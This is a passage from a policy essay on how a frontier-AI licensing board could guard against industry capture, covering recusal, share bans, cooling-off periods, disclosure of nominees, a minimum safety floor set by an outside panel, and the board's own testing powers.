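The developers' opponents could have nomination rights too. On the board of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, unions are the natural counterweight to employers, but AI developers have no such obvious counterpart. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the economic interests of many established groups, including universities, lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. A lawyers' association might nominate someone who votes against a model because it competes with lawyers. An insurer that would have to pay for accidents has a more useful interest, though it too might prefer no model to a slightly risky one.

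Opposing nominators also need technical staff. A consumer nominee who can't interpret a test of biological capabilities would be at as much of a disadvantage as a FINRA customer choosing an arbitrator. Public money could pay for her advisers; having a developer pay for them would recreate the problem with the FDA's patient representatives.

### Recusal

Reserve Bank directors seem to have stayed out of supervisory decisions about their own firms, so recusal can work when a decision concerns a specific firm. The fishery councils' 10 per cent threshold, which rarely made anyone abstain, would be much stricter in AI, where several developers might each have more than 10 per cent of the market. If the threshold applied to votes on general rules, it could keep every developer's employee from voting on anything important.

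The board could treat individual licences and general rules differently. When a company applied for a licence, members who worked for any frontier developer would not take part in the decision or see the test results. The other six members would decide, at 0.3 in the example. Industry members would still help write the general rules, at 0.4.

This would keep rivals from blocking each other's models or learning their secrets. But the person who best understands a new training method may work for the applicant's closest competitor, and the board would lose her advice on the case that needs it. The board could ask her general questions in writing before the application arrives, but that might miss problems that only show up in the results.

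### Cooling-off and divestment

Evidence on Reserve Bank directors' share purchases gives some support for banning board members from owning shares in AI developers. The ban should apply throughout a member's term, as the Federal Reserve's rule does, and should cover options and unvested shares, which can be worth a lot of money to an AI researcher.

Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a company and its overseer, have less evidence behind them, but the AI industry already has an example of the kind of move they are meant to delay. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints most of the company's directors and is meant to hold the company to its mission. According to Anthropic, the law professor and former judge Tino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and stepped down to join the company. Social Science Space (2026) reports that he was leaving two other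 posts on 10 August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

Neither account suggests that Cuéllar did the trust's work badly, and the trust is not a regulator. But a licensing board member who expected such a job might hesitate to anger the company offering it. Requiring members to wait two years after leaving the board before taking such a job would reduce that risk.

Both rules would make it harder to recruit members. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought there were few credible leaders in AI policy who had no ties to industry and wouldn't seek a job there after government. Few people would give up millions of dollars in shares for a board seat. Those who did might, like Coxon, already be alarmed about AI, so a rule meant to keep out lax members could produce an unusually strict board.

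A long wait before joining the board would be especially harmful because the member's knowledge would be out of date. The board could accept someone straight from a laboratory if she sold her shares, then pay her to wait two years after leaving the board before returning to industry. This would give the board current knowledge and reduce the influence of her future job prospects on her decisions, though she might still sympathise with her old colleagues.

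### Publishing the names

The board could publish the developers' full list of nominees, with each nominee's shares, grants and past employers, and the official's reasons for each rejection. This would cost very little and make it easier to spot a list padded with hopeless candidates. But some good people might refuse to stand if they risked a public rejection.

Disclosure would be useful for the supposedly independent members too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) complains that a prominent article on AI policy did not make some of its authors' industry ties clear. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large percentage had.

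But most experts in that study doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. If everyone qualified for the job has industry ties, disclosing those ties doesn't give the appointing authority anyone else to choose.

### A safety floor the board can't lower

A separate technical panel could set minimum tests that every licensed model must pass, and the board could make those tests harder but not easier. The evidence for this from the fishery councils is stronger than the evidence from any of the cases for changing who nominates members. In the nine-seat example, a minimum that ruled out anything laxer than 0.4 would keep the result at 0.4 in all three situations, even with a binding list.

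Senator Maria Cantwell proposed something similar in October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Congress had passed none of the proposals for mandatory federal requirements when Tam's *United States* reviewed them in late 2026. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, likewise wants public oversight to lead and self-regulatory bodies to have a narrow role.

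Fisheries scientists can estimate how large a catch a stock will survive, but there is no comparable number for AI, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. The panel might therefore set the floor in the wrong place and keep a harmless model off the market, and the board couldn't correct the mistake. Such mistakes would do less harm if the panel revised the floor often. The old floor should stay in force until the panel replaces it, so that nobody can remove it by delaying the revision.

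Developers could also try to influence the panel. Academic capture came up in ten of the 17 interviews, and university researchers often depend on companies for computing power. Fishery councils appoint their own scientific committees, but if an AI board did the same, a lax majority could choose lax scientists, so NIST or another body outside the board should appoint the panel.

A floor does not help a newcomer whose safe model the board refuses to license. That developer needs a quick appeal to a supervisor who can overturn the refusal. If the board were private, the courts would probably require such a supervisor anyway.

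### Who would brief the board?

Developers could object that all these restrictions would leave the board knowing only what companies choose to tell it. This objection is serious, because a board that relies on company briefings can make the decision a company wants even if no member has a conflict of interest.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes OpenAI's safety process at the time. One team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and directors. The directors could overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they relied on the advisory group to tell them when they might need to, and Altman appointed its members.

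An industry nominee on a licensing board might know less than the objection assumes. Her employer could forbid her to discuss its unreleased models, and she would never have seen those of its rivals. She would still know how laboratories generally build and test models, but the board could learn much of that from someone who recently left a laboratory and holds no shares, or from an adviser without a vote.

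To learn about a particular model, the board would need a legal right to test it, read the complete records and question the company's staff without their managers present. It would also need its own testers, who could repeat some of the company's tests without warning. Cantwell's framework would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need. The drawbacks would include high salaries and a greater risk of leaks, since more people would handle unreleased models.

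Even good testers can miss a problem that only an insider would think of. The board could bring in engineers from several developers as non-voting advisers before it had any applications to consider. It could ask each how a rival might cheat on the tests, a question they would have a strong incentive to answer.
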